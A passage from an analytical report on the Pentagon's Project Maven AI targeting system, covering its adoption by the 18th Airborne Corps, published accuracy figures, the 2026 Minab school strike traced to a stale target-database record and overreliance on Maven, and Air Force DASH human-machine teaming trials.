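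The loose goals also have a drawback. A warrant officer at the December 2025 exercise told the U.S. Department of War that he liked Scarlet Dragon because it had no defined timelines or deliverables. That freedom encourages people to try things and lets them fail without much consequence. But an exercise without a standard set in advance can't show that a system is good enough for war. Somebody has to set that standard elsewhere, and the published accounts of Scarlet Dragon do not mention one.

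### How soldiers noticed a failing algorithm

During the corps's work with Maven, soldiers noticed that one of the algorithms was performing worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they had used it enough to know it could do better. They took the problem to the developers, and together they made and tested a quick series of changes until the algorithm worked better in different kinds of weather.

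The soldiers had found an ordinary case of drift, and several things allowed them to act on it. They used the algorithm often enough to notice that it had got worse, even though it hadn't failed. They knew the developers and could reach them directly. The developers' contracts let them work on a problem nobody had foreseen. A Patriot crew that spotted a fault in 2003 had no comparable way to get it fixed.

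Probasco tells the story in three sentences, without a date or figures, so readers cannot judge how far the algorithm had declined before the soldiers noticed, or how long the repair took. It is also unclear whether the soldiers noticed more false alerts or more missed vehicles.

At other times, operators who noticed a drop in accuracy switched the algorithms off. Probasco calls this justified scepticism and contrasts it with the soldiers' first reaction to AI for artillery, which one of them summed up as "This s--- don't work." Experience had taught them to distrust particular algorithms in particular conditions, which was more useful than distrusting all of them. They could switch algorithms off because Maven lets users choose which ones to run, and because artillery staff usually have more time than a Patriot crew facing an incoming missile. This safeguard only works if enough people remain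 who can search the images themselves. A headquarters that has cut its targeting cell because the software is fast may be unable to work without it.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested the same working relationship on a larger scale. The corps sent people to Europe to help set up a targeting cell that shared intelligence with the Ukrainians. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The staff gathered more satellite images and asked Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division for better algorithms. The companies retrained them overnight, partly on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. By May the corps was regularly passing on what it called "points of interest", as many as 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest, according to Kraus.

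The earlier exercises helped make overnight retraining possible, since it would have been hard to arrange with strangers. The daily totals count the points the cell produced without measuring how many were correct, and a model retrained overnight gets little testing before people rely on it.

Soldiers can't rely on the software to detect its own errors. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but rated its confidence at 90%, Military Times reported in March 2026. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the case, blamed training data that didn't suit the task.

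Maven also slowed down because it lacked computing power, a problem unrelated to its models. The number of users quadrupled within a year, but in August 2024 the system was still running on the computing power it had in 2017. Soldiers could notice the delay, but the fix had to come from the budget of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the imagery agency that had taken over much of Project Maven in January 2023. ExecutiveGov (2025) reports that the NGA later bought enough computing power to keep up.

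### Three officers and what they measured

Cukor secured the money, contracts and companies for the project. O'Callaghan made the software part of how the corps directs its fire, and during exercises he repeatedly introduced engineers to soldiers who had problems for them to solve. General Michael "Erik" Kurilla, who commanded the corps when Scarlet Dragon began, told his staff in 2020 that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps", and he had the authority to give them time and troops for it. Robert Work had earlier used his senior position in the Pentagon to protect the project.

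Probasco argues that the project succeeded because some of its leaders were "trilingual", meaning fluent in military operations, technology and contracting. The Pentagon already valued officers who understood both operations and technology. She adds contracting because an officer and an engineer may agree on what the unit needs and then wait years for permission to buy it. Cukor had supervised acquisition officers for the Marine Corps and traced his contracting strategy to that experience. O'Callaghan had enlisted in the Navy before becoming an Army artillery officer, coordinated fire support at several levels and taken the Army's course on space operations. His colleagues said he also knew the Army's contracting rules in detail.

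The argument is plausible, but it is based on one successful project, and much of the evidence comes from people who worked for or with these officers. The study doesn't compare Maven with projects that had similar leaders and failed, or with projects that divided the three skills among a team. The second comparison would be more useful to most armed forces, which can form a team more easily than they can find another officer like O'Callaghan.

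Kurilla judged the project by how efficiently the corps could target, not by whether it met software milestones. This let the team abandon an approach that wasn't helping, even if the software was on schedule. It also gave soldiers and engineers a shared test, since neither could claim success while the targeting cell remained slow. Probasco recommends that other leaders also hold teams to measures of effectiveness instead of measures of performance.

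Efficient targeting is closer to the military purpose than a finished piece of software, but it is still a measure of performance, because a cell can work quickly and choose the wrong targets. Kurilla's test was sound for an exercise, where the organisers know which targets are real. In war, commanders also need to measure mistakes and results. The NGA's later public statements emphasised a measure further from the military purpose. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* that the best measure of a year was how quickly the agency ran its models, and that it had cut the delay by 80%.

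Cukor's most disputed choice was to send barely tested systems to real wars. He argued that soldiers would learn to use AI, and developers would learn to improve it, only if it reached the battlefield before it was ready. Experience in Somalia and Ukraine partly supports him, because the software improved in both places after it was used in real conditions. But early mistakes most endanger the people under the drone, who have no part in designing the experiment. Cukor told his team not to break the law but, by Manson's account, was less troubled about breaking policy. His case weakened as Maven moved from suggesting where an analyst might look to feeding a fast targeting process, where an immature algorithm does more harm.

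### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that it let about 20 people match a targeting cell of more than 2,000. The larger cell handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco says many regard it as the most efficient in American military history, and her report credits the corps with matching its "performance".

She does not define performance or give a source for the comparison. Other versions of the claim differ. CSET's summary of the study refers to "artillery firing efficiency" with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers, while Army Times says that 20 soldiers managed the same workload as the 2003 cell, which had covered a wide area and many targets. Equal speed per target, equal firing efficiency and equal total workload would be different achievements, and the sources don't give the number of targets, the time taken or the size of the area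 for either group.

The conditions also differed. The 2003 cell worked during an invasion, against an enemy that was moving and hiding among civilians. The corps got its results in a series of exercises that had started with an inflatable tank in the open, and its soldiers knew that a wrong choice would hurt nobody.

The two headcounts may not measure the same thing. Probasco writes that the corps had roughly 20 people "in its targeting cell", while the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. If the larger number includes people who supported the cell from elsewhere, a fair count for Maven would also include the embedded engineers, the testers, the agency staff who maintain the data and the employees of at least 21 companies. Including them would fit Goldfarb and Lindsay's prediction that AI makes forces more complex.

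None of the accounts reports whether anyone measured the quality of decisions, or how many targets each cell wrongly approved or wrongly dismissed. The claim is good evidence that Maven removed a great deal of clerical work, which agrees with the fall from 743 minutes to less than one, but it is not evidence that 20 people with Maven choose targets as well as 2,000 did without it.

Army leaders want to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If 20 people did nothing else and split the work evenly, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, including the analyst's look at the image, the legal check and the approval. That may be plenty for obvious cases, but it is very little for a building that has changed hands or a truck that might be a launcher. In 2025 Whitworth reported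 that a targeting cell in an exercise had cut the time between detection and engagement from hours to minutes, and Breaking Defense (2025) quotes him repeating the aim of 1,000 high-quality decisions. Neither he nor Probasco explains how anyone would measure the quality.

The totals for real operations have the same gap. An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding large language models had raised it to 5,000. These figures describe capacity. If a force hits more targets, it needs a lower error rate to keep the number of mistakes from rising. At a constant error rate of 1%, for example, 100 strikes a day would include one wrong target and 5,000 would include 50.

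### Published accuracy figures

The Pentagon has released few accuracy figures for Maven's algorithms, and they come from different years and tasks. The earliest dates from the first week of combat trials on drone video; Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* takes it from Defense One. The fullest set is Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times was still quoting in March 2026.

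| Period | What the figure describes | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week of combat trials | Algorithm identifying people, vehicles and types of building | About 80% accurate | Trajectory Magazine |
| Early use in Somalia | Maven's detections | More than half wrong | Kraus |
| Published 2024 | Maven identifying objects, overall | About 60% correct | Military Times |
| Published 2024 | Human analysts | 84% correct | Military Times |
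| Published 2024 | Maven in bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% correct | Military Times |

The first two rows could both be true, even though they seem to contradict each other. As in the launcher example, a detector can sort most objects correctly while most of its alerts are wrong. "Accuracy" can mean the share of objects sorted correctly or the share of alerts that are right, and the reports don't specify which. The fall from 80% to 60% therefore does not show that the algorithms got worse. By 2024 they were also being used on more kinds of object, in more places, with data from satellites as well as drones.

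The drop to below 30% in poor visibility is the most useful figure for a commander, because staff can check the forecast for that condition. It also suggests how serious the problem with changing weather could have been if the corps's soldiers had not noticed it.

Analysts outperformed the algorithms in 2024, although they could not look at nearly as many images. None of these figures measures how well analysts do with an algorithm's help, which is how the corps works. For a rough estimate, suppose that both look at the same objects, that the algorithm is right 60% of the time and the analyst 84%, and that their mistakes are independent. At least one of them will then be right about 94% of the time. But in about 43% of cases one will be right and the other wrong, and someone will have to settle the disagreement.

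An analyst who almost never disagrees with such an algorithm is therefore probably not checking it. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly approving Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer may have been looking at tanks in open fields, where the algorithm was nearly always right. With average images, accepting one conclusion after another that quickly would suggest that the officer was not checking them.

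Newer public statements contain no comparable numbers. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's accuracy as high without giving a percentage. The agency has since introduced formal criteria for evaluating models and a standard "model card", a short record of a model's purpose and performance. When Whitworth described this scheme in MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, the agency had approved two models, one of them Maven's. This is progress for users inside the government, who may be able to read the card. Outsiders still have no better figure than the old 60%, which is a poor guide to Maven today because algorithms have improved a great deal since 2024.

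Recognising objects is also only part of targeting, because an algorithm can identify every truck correctly without identifying who is driving. Whitworth said in 2025 that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants requires several layers of data, and Defense One (2025) reports that he considered analysts' training essential to improving accuracy.

### Quarrels, unpaid work and dependence on a few people

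Cukor made enemies inside the government when he shifted the project from intelligence to artillery. Intelligence officials had expected its money and technology to help their analysts. Manson describes much of Cukor's work as an effort to bypass the intelligence organisations. He may have had to, since the corps got a tool in a few years that those organisations had not built for it. But operations staff who use Maven still depend on intelligence agencies to keep the records of known sites correct, so bad feeling between the two groups can eventually affect the data.

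Contractors also faced distrust. Company leaders told Probasco that some officials saw them as "just contractors" or "dirty contractors". Palantir had added to the hostility by suing the Army in 2016 over access to Army contracts, and it irritated even its supporters by putting its branding on Project Maven documents. Cukor advised the company to be less arrogant, and one of its senior engineers went around the Pentagon listening to complaints. Project plans rarely include this kind of work, but soldiers who despise the engineers they work with are unlikely to tell them that an algorithm is getting worse.

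Some colleagues accused Cukor of favouring Palantir. He denies it, and Manson understands that no investigation upheld the accusation. She told Hendrix that Cukor probably always expected Palantir to win the contest for the display. Competition may therefore have been more genuine for vision algorithms, which the project could replace, than for the platform that everything else had to fit into.

Several companies worked without pay for a time. Some started before they had a contract, some did more than their contract covered, and a few took part at a loss because they thought the project important or the technical problem interesting. This suggests that contractors did not care only about money. But unpaid work is an unreliable way to support a system that needs constant maintenance, because a small start-up can't work for nothing for long. The practice favours firms with other income, which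 will reasonably hope to recover their investment later. Palantir made little from Maven at first but gained a foothold in the Pentagon, and some officials now worry about depending on it. One of Probasco's contacts complained that industry was tired of demonstrations that led nowhere.

The project's reliance on a few people worried the Pentagon's inspector general, who examined its contracts between October 2020 and October 2021. The inspector general found that Project Maven's office had monitored the contracts closely and successfully, using its own methods because the Pentagon's usual ones did not suit AI. But the office had not written those methods down, so the monitoring could lapse as the project grew and its staff changed. The office responded with a description of each role, a standard procedure and a guide to buying, and the inspector general closed the recommendation on the matter.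 The finding is narrower than Probasco's praise for it might suggest. The investigators, who worked remotely because of the pandemic, checked whether officials had supervised the contracts properly but did not assess whether the algorithms worked.

Maven spread largely through people like O'Callaghan, who knew artillery, and Cukor, who had contacts. A newcomer can learn to run the weekly meeting from a written procedure, but can't get that knowledge or those contacts from one. Maven reached Somalia because of a personal acquaintance, and U.S. Central Command became a major user after Kurilla took over. General Chris Donahue, who succeeded Kurilla at the corps, continued the work, but a less interested successor could have let it lapse.

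The corps has since made the arrangement less dependent on individuals. It has a chief technical officer, holds Scarlet Dragon three times a year and planned to open a permanent workshop in January 2026, where soldiers can develop ideas with companies and universities. Some soldiers have also begun to build their own tools. DefenseScoop reported in 2026 that an intelligence battalion in the corps's 82nd Airborne Division had been using its own AI tools inside Maven since October to combine records of personnel, equipment and property. Mistakes in an equipment list are easy to correct, so this work is a good way for soldiers to learn how such tools go wrong.

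## The Minab school strike of 2026: outdated data and misplaced reliance

U.S. Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used Maven to prepare its opening attack on Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the joint US-Israeli war, a US missile strike destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's forces, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a Guard facility. An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that did not feed that database.

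The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the account of what went wrong comes mostly from anonymous officials. The most detailed version is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Some of its sources took part in the inquiry but were not free to describe everything they knew.

The evidence that the missiles were American is firmer. Reuters reported as early as 5 March that an initial military review had found US forces probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Drop Site News later obtained pictures of fragments from the site, and an independent weapons inspector thought they all came from Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. Iran has no known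 Tomahawks. President Trump has nevertheless said he doesn't think the United States was responsible.

The investigators submitted their report in April. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, planned to withhold it until after the congressional elections. On 22 November, after the elections, the Pentagon still had not explained the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian regional site's summary of an article in The Atlantic. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of its completion. But the Pentagon says the inquiry is still going on, which would mean the 30 days have not begun.

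The delay makes it harder for others to learn from the strike. The British government published the main findings on the Tornado the year after the Patriot battery shot it down, so crews and engineers elsewhere could study the faults. Other headquarters that use Maven have only press reports about Minab, unless the Pentagon has briefed them privately.

### The strike and its victims

Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m. The school's staff then phoned parents to ask them to collect their children, according to the news agency AP, which reconstructed the day from video, satellite images and interviews. State media announced at 10.15 that all schools would close. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on his way. He heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving.

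Bloomberg's sources say two Tomahawks hit the school and its grounds, but AP could not verify the number. Other munitions struck at least five buildings in the Guard compound next door.

The death toll differs by source. Airwars, a London group that tracks recent conflicts, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Minab's prosecutor gave a final figure of 156 in April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. Iranian state media settled on 168, but *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), an early report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, attributes a figure of at least 175 to them. The Airwars range deserves the most weight because the group checked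 individual victims, although it had to rely on open sources. Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet on the first day of the war.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports from old satellite images that nothing separated the building from the rest of the Guard compound until about ten years before the strike, when builders put up a wall. Commercial images suggest that the walls and separate entrances were finished by 2017, and one from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school operated openly, and Reuters found it in a search of Iranian business listings.

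The base had not closed. Iranian online maps showed living quarters for a coastal missile unit about 165 yards from the school, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. If he was right, the old record was wrong about one building in a compound that still had a military use. An analyst who checked only whether the Guard still had a base in Minab would have found that it did and had no reason to look further. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", which means it was not hit by a missile meant for the base.

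In June, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) revealed the analyst's 2019 remarks. While studying possible future targets in Iran, the analyst had noted the changes in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official database, and nobody passed the information to commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years without updating the targeting record. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst who thought the building looked like a school told one other person.

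Targeting staff were also using imagery that was seven years old. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that these pictures did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the other dates, because the walls and the football pitch were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. Perhaps the pictures were older than reported, and newer ones would have solved the problem. But they may have shown signs of the school that nobody recognised, in which case newer pictures would only have shown the same signs.

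The Minab strike is a severe case of stale data. The usual tests of Maven's models would not have revealed the problem, because they measure how well an algorithm recognises objects in images, not whether a stored record still matches the place it describes.

### The old target database and its replacement

The official record is in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), for which the Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible. MIDB dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual data entry. Pentagon targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats it as the authoritative source on foreign military sites and as the national database for target and no-strike lists.

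Keeping both lists in one database makes them easier to compare, but it also makes the comparison a weaker safeguard. Staff who checked the Minab building against the no-strike list would have learned it was a school only if someone had already entered it as one. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence updated the no-strike lists until Hegseth cut its staff. Wes Bryant, who led a branch there, told AP that people in the Pentagon knew the list was out of date.

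People outside the Pentagon also knew of the weaknesses. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor that had criticised the Army's Patriot claims in the 1990s, described MIDB as having "long-standing deficiencies". A replacement called MARS is supposed to automate more of the work. Both databases are now in use, but the full move to MARS is years behind schedule, and the authoritative targeting data is still in MIDB. At least two tools in which analysts write remarks about images have historically not been connected to MIDB, and people familiar with them say the resulting problems continue.

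Earlier efforts to update old targeting data show how long the work takes. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data on Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to correct it by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies needed more than a year to update several thousand targets there with new satellite images and other intelligence. A command that discovers the same problem in the last week before a war cannot repeat that effort, however good its software is, and can only check the targets it plans to strike first or strike fewer targets.

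Automation in MARS could speed up routine work, but it would not by itself have saved the school. The useful fact was already in digital form in 2019, but someone still had to connect the analyst's tool to the database, and someone had to be responsible for checking the remark and updating the label.

### A thousand targets in a few days

In late February the Trump administration demanded a first attack overwhelming enough to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says talks with Iran had collapsed shortly beforehand, leaving only days to assess and approve the targets.

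The Guard's naval forces were high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site, still under its old classification, into Maven with other possible targets, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists, including matching targets to the operation's aims, had taken staffs hours in earlier conflicts, but much of this work took several minutes with Maven.

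The site then went through the usual reviews, which have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. But the reviewers all started from the belief that the building belonged to the Guard, and investigators found that confidence in this label stayed high throughout. A lawyer who receives a target marked as a naval facility, for example, can check whether attacking such a facility is lawful but has no obvious reason to ask whether the label is correct.

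Additional reviewers help only if they can make different mistakes. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 50% chance of catching a wrong label. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss the error about 3% of the time. If they all read the same record and look at the same old picture, whatever misleads one will probably mislead the others, and the chance that all five miss the error may stay close to 50%.

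Time was short as well. The number of people who reviewed the targets is not public, but an invented example gives a sense of scale:

| Illustration: reviewing 1,000 targets in three days | |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | 10 |
| Hours worked by each | 12 a day for 3 days, or 36 |
| Total working time | 360 hours, or 21,600 minutes |
| One person's time for each target | about 22 minutes |
| The same time divided among five stages of review | about 4 minutes a stage |

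Twenty-two minutes might be enough to confirm that a radar station is still where it was last month, but it is not long for working out which buildings in a mixed compound are still military. Four minutes is hardly enough to read the file. In practice, the time per target would be even shorter, because the example allows none for meals, meetings or targets that need a second look.

Based on the same figures, the shortage of time seems to be only part of the explanation. If a reviewer needed five minutes to compare each target's file with a recent commercial image, checking all 1,000 would take about 83 hours, less than a quarter of the time available. The command could also have started with the oldest records, but somebody would have had to decide that old records were dangerous in themselves and make the date of each one easy to see.

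### Who was supposed to catch the error

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target, officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg. It isn't clear where they got the idea. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but said that people who use tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from what the contract says.

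Palantir's answer may well be contractually correct, but the company might still have been able to prevent the misunderstanding. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, some of them with high security clearances at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa. Their job is to keep the software running on secure networks. In the 18th Airborne Corps, company engineers had also watched soldiers use Maven and taught them how it worked. Someone doing the same work in Tampa would have had a chance to hear what the staff believed and correct it. Public reports do not establish whether anyone there knew about the misunderstanding.

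Responsibility was fully assigned on paper, but nobody checked the database record against the actual building. Pentagon doctrine makes commanders responsible for the decision to strike and requires them to distinguish military objectives from civilian ones. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the database, and Palantir maintains the software. Each group could do what it saw as its own job without making that check.

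Doctrine offered a procedure for this called target vetting, in which officials review the intelligence behind a target, including any new images and any disagreement about what the site is. Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official called skipping it for the first day of a new campaign "unthinkable". Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it is unclear whether the command used this procedure. If it did, the vetting missed a disagreement that had been on file for almost seven years.

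Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a moribund career. The armed forces had spent two decades on counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. The two remarks are slightly in tension, since a command with too few trained people may be unable to verify its intelligence as Shanahan rightly expects.

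### The civilian-harm team that did not review the site

In 2025, the Trump administration also ended a Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm. The Biden administration had built up teams for this work after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the resulting programme, which began in 2022 and called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and closer analysis of the risks before an attack.

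Hegseth cut the staff of several such teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no one on it reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory.

These specialists would have started by asking who lives, works or studies near the target, which the others had little reason to ask. A map of civilian activity around the base might well have included a school that was listed online. The officials, more cautiously, say it is unclear whether the team's checks would have raised doubts about Minab. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year, but that claim covers many operations and does not show that the policies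 would have saved this school.

The staffing figures fit the earlier illustration. Ten people working 36 hours each could have spent about 22 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. The one remaining person could have spent about two. In practice the team would have concentrated on targets near homes, schools and hospitals, but one person still could not have examined most of those targets.

### Checks added to Maven and to targeting procedure

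After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, searching for facts that would rule it out and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, but the details are not public. In June the Pentagon began a separate but similar AI effort. Targeting experts had suggested, for instance, that software could compare target records with public sources such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person.

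Maven now does at least part of what some staff had wrongly believed it already did. Palantir was able to add this within months, which suggests that the obstacle had not been mainly technical. Engineers can build a check for old records once somebody tells them that old records are a problem, and the analysts and targeting officers who used the data were best placed to tell them.

How much protection the new functions give depends on their sources. A program that compares a MIDB record with other entries copied from MIDB will find that they agree. It needs information that does not come from MIDB, such as recent commercial images, business listings or the remarks in the analysts' separate tools. Commanders would also need to know how many wrong labels the program misses, not just that it has caught "some anomalies". They could perhaps measure this by giving it records with known errors.

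A better check could also increase the reliance on Maven that caused trouble before. Staff once expected Maven to flag stale information without good reason. Now that they have a reason, they may look less carefully at targets that pass. The revised doctrine encourages more caution by telling commands to set guidance on reducing civilian injuries and to consider criteria for positively identifying a target. Central Command also held a symposium on civilian harm in October. Rebuilding the team of ten would matter more, but there is no report that it has done so.

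### Human error or a failure of the combined system

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) attributed the strike to human error rather than to AI, which some people had blamed outright in the first weeks. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a target list for years. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

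The later reporting supports much of this. People gave the building its military label and failed to change it. No published evidence indicates that an image-recognition model mistook the school for a naval facility, or that software decided by itself to attack it. Headlines that blame the strike on AI go further than the officials' account, in which reliance on AI was one of several causes, along with old intelligence, rushed planning and the cuts to civilian-harm staff.

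But Albergotti wrote in March, months before officials involved in the inquiry described how staff had relied on Maven. By their account, the software did not create the wrong label, but it did affect how staff behaved. They could prepare a very long list in very little time, and some believed the software was also checking it. Albergotti's remark that AI could easily have found the school also supports the case against the combined system. If the tools could do that, the command and its suppliers had built a process that used them to prepare targets faster but not to check the targets.

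Without Maven, the wrong label would still have been in MIDB, and because the Guard's naval forces were a priority, planners might well have chosen the same building from a shorter list. But they would have found it much harder to prepare more than 1,000 targets in a few days, and might have had to postpone some or ask for more time. AI therefore probably helped an old human error pass through quickly, and it may have made people less watchful. The extent of any loss of vigilance is unknown, since the officials have not said how many staff held the mistaken belief about Maven or whether any of them skipped a check because of it.

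The role of large language models is even less certain. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Anthropic's Claude, which was built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents while Maven itself could suggest and rank targets. Neither account shows that Claude suggested the school as a target.

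The UN mission assessed the strike by the attacker's legal duties. It judged that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and considered this worse than negligence, according to the Los Angeles Times. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The mission's report is not binding. Under its test, a command that could have checked the building had a duty to do so whichever tools it used, regardless of how blame is divided between analysts and software.

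### Did the number of targets struck measure success?

The Pentagon reported on the war mainly in numbers, above all the 13,000 targets its forces hit in the first weeks. An Airwars analysis found that the campaign covered more sites in its opening days than any other recent American or Israeli campaign, including the one in Gaza. These figures show that Central Command could find, approve and strike targets very quickly, as Maven's supporters had promised.

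A count of targets can be a reasonable guide to effectiveness if planners know what they need to destroy. If they had identified every launcher that could threaten ships in the Gulf, they could use the share destroyed to help estimate the remaining danger. But the total of 13,000 isn't measured against any such list. It counts a missile launcher and an empty barracks equally, and it leaves out how quickly Iran could repair or replace what it lost.

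The opening attack was meant to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, but Iran did respond, and by November the Pentagon had acknowledged 23 American military deaths and more than 850 wounded. A smaller attack might have led to greater losses, so these do not prove that the bombing failed. But according to 72news.ru, Trump was by then considering new strikes to stop Iran from rebuilding its nuclear and missile programmes, which suggests that hitting 13,000 targets had not held those programmes back for long.

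Critics also object that the totals hide the harm to civilians. In Responsible Statecraft's *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase ‘precision strikes’ absurd* (2026), the war correspondent Azmat Khan accuses the Pentagon of still manipulating the truth about civilian deaths. Congress has had trouble judging for itself. A 3 March memo barred support for congressional visits to the region without Hegseth's personal approval, and the Pentagon refused Senator Chris Murphy's request to visit its Al Udeid base in Qatar. Murphy asked how Congress could decide whether to fund a war it was not allowed to see.

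Precision in the technical sense is a measure of performance that describes how close a weapon lands to its aim point. The Minab strike succeeded by that measure because the missiles reached the building on the target list, and a tally of targets struck would count it as a hit.

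## Building tools beside the staff: Air Force trials and U.S. Transportation Command

Before the Minab strike, some Central Command staff expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence, although Palantir did not consider that to be what the software was for. Developers who sit beside the staff have a chance to hear such beliefs and correct them. The 18th Airborne Corps and its suppliers worked together in 90-day cycles, but two other American organisations have built tools in days. The Air Force did so in 2025, in trials that used invented problems and a comparison group. U.S. Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves troops and cargo around the world for the other commands, did so for real problems during the war with Iran, but there is no published comparison.

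### Three trials in Las Vegas

The Air Force calls its trials DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Each of the three trials in 2025 brought developers and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, to an unclassified site in Las Vegas for about two weeks. Most developers came from companies, but one team in each trial came from the Air Force's battle laboratory.

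The first trial, in April, involved American and Canadian battle managers. They had to decide which actions were possible, permitted and desirable in situations that might call for an attack, a rescue or a resupply. According to an official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), they first went through a simulated battle with only their existing tools, which gave the organisers a baseline. They then faced similar scenarios with the new software. The design is sensible, but because the software always came second, practice may account for part of the improvement.

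In July the task was to choose the best available weapon system for an already identified target. Developers watched crews do this unaided, then designed tools and revised them after testing. The organisers compared people working alone with people using the software, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The September trial added British operators and required complete courses of action, which are plans covering details such as routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Problems included finding new bases for aircraft whose airfield had been damaged and protecting a disabled ship.

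| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Speed | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; people made 3 in about 16 minutes | Plans in under 1 minute; people took about 19 minutes |
| Number of options | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options | At least one tool made more plans than people did; no ratio published |
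| Quality | Errors on par with people's | Accuracy on par with people's, but some plans unusable | Best tool: 97% usable; people: 48% usable |

Most of these figures come from official releases, which omit how many battle managers took part and who judged the plans. The plan counts for DASH 2 come from Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, who spoke to reporters that September.

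### Why equal accuracy can mean many more bad plans

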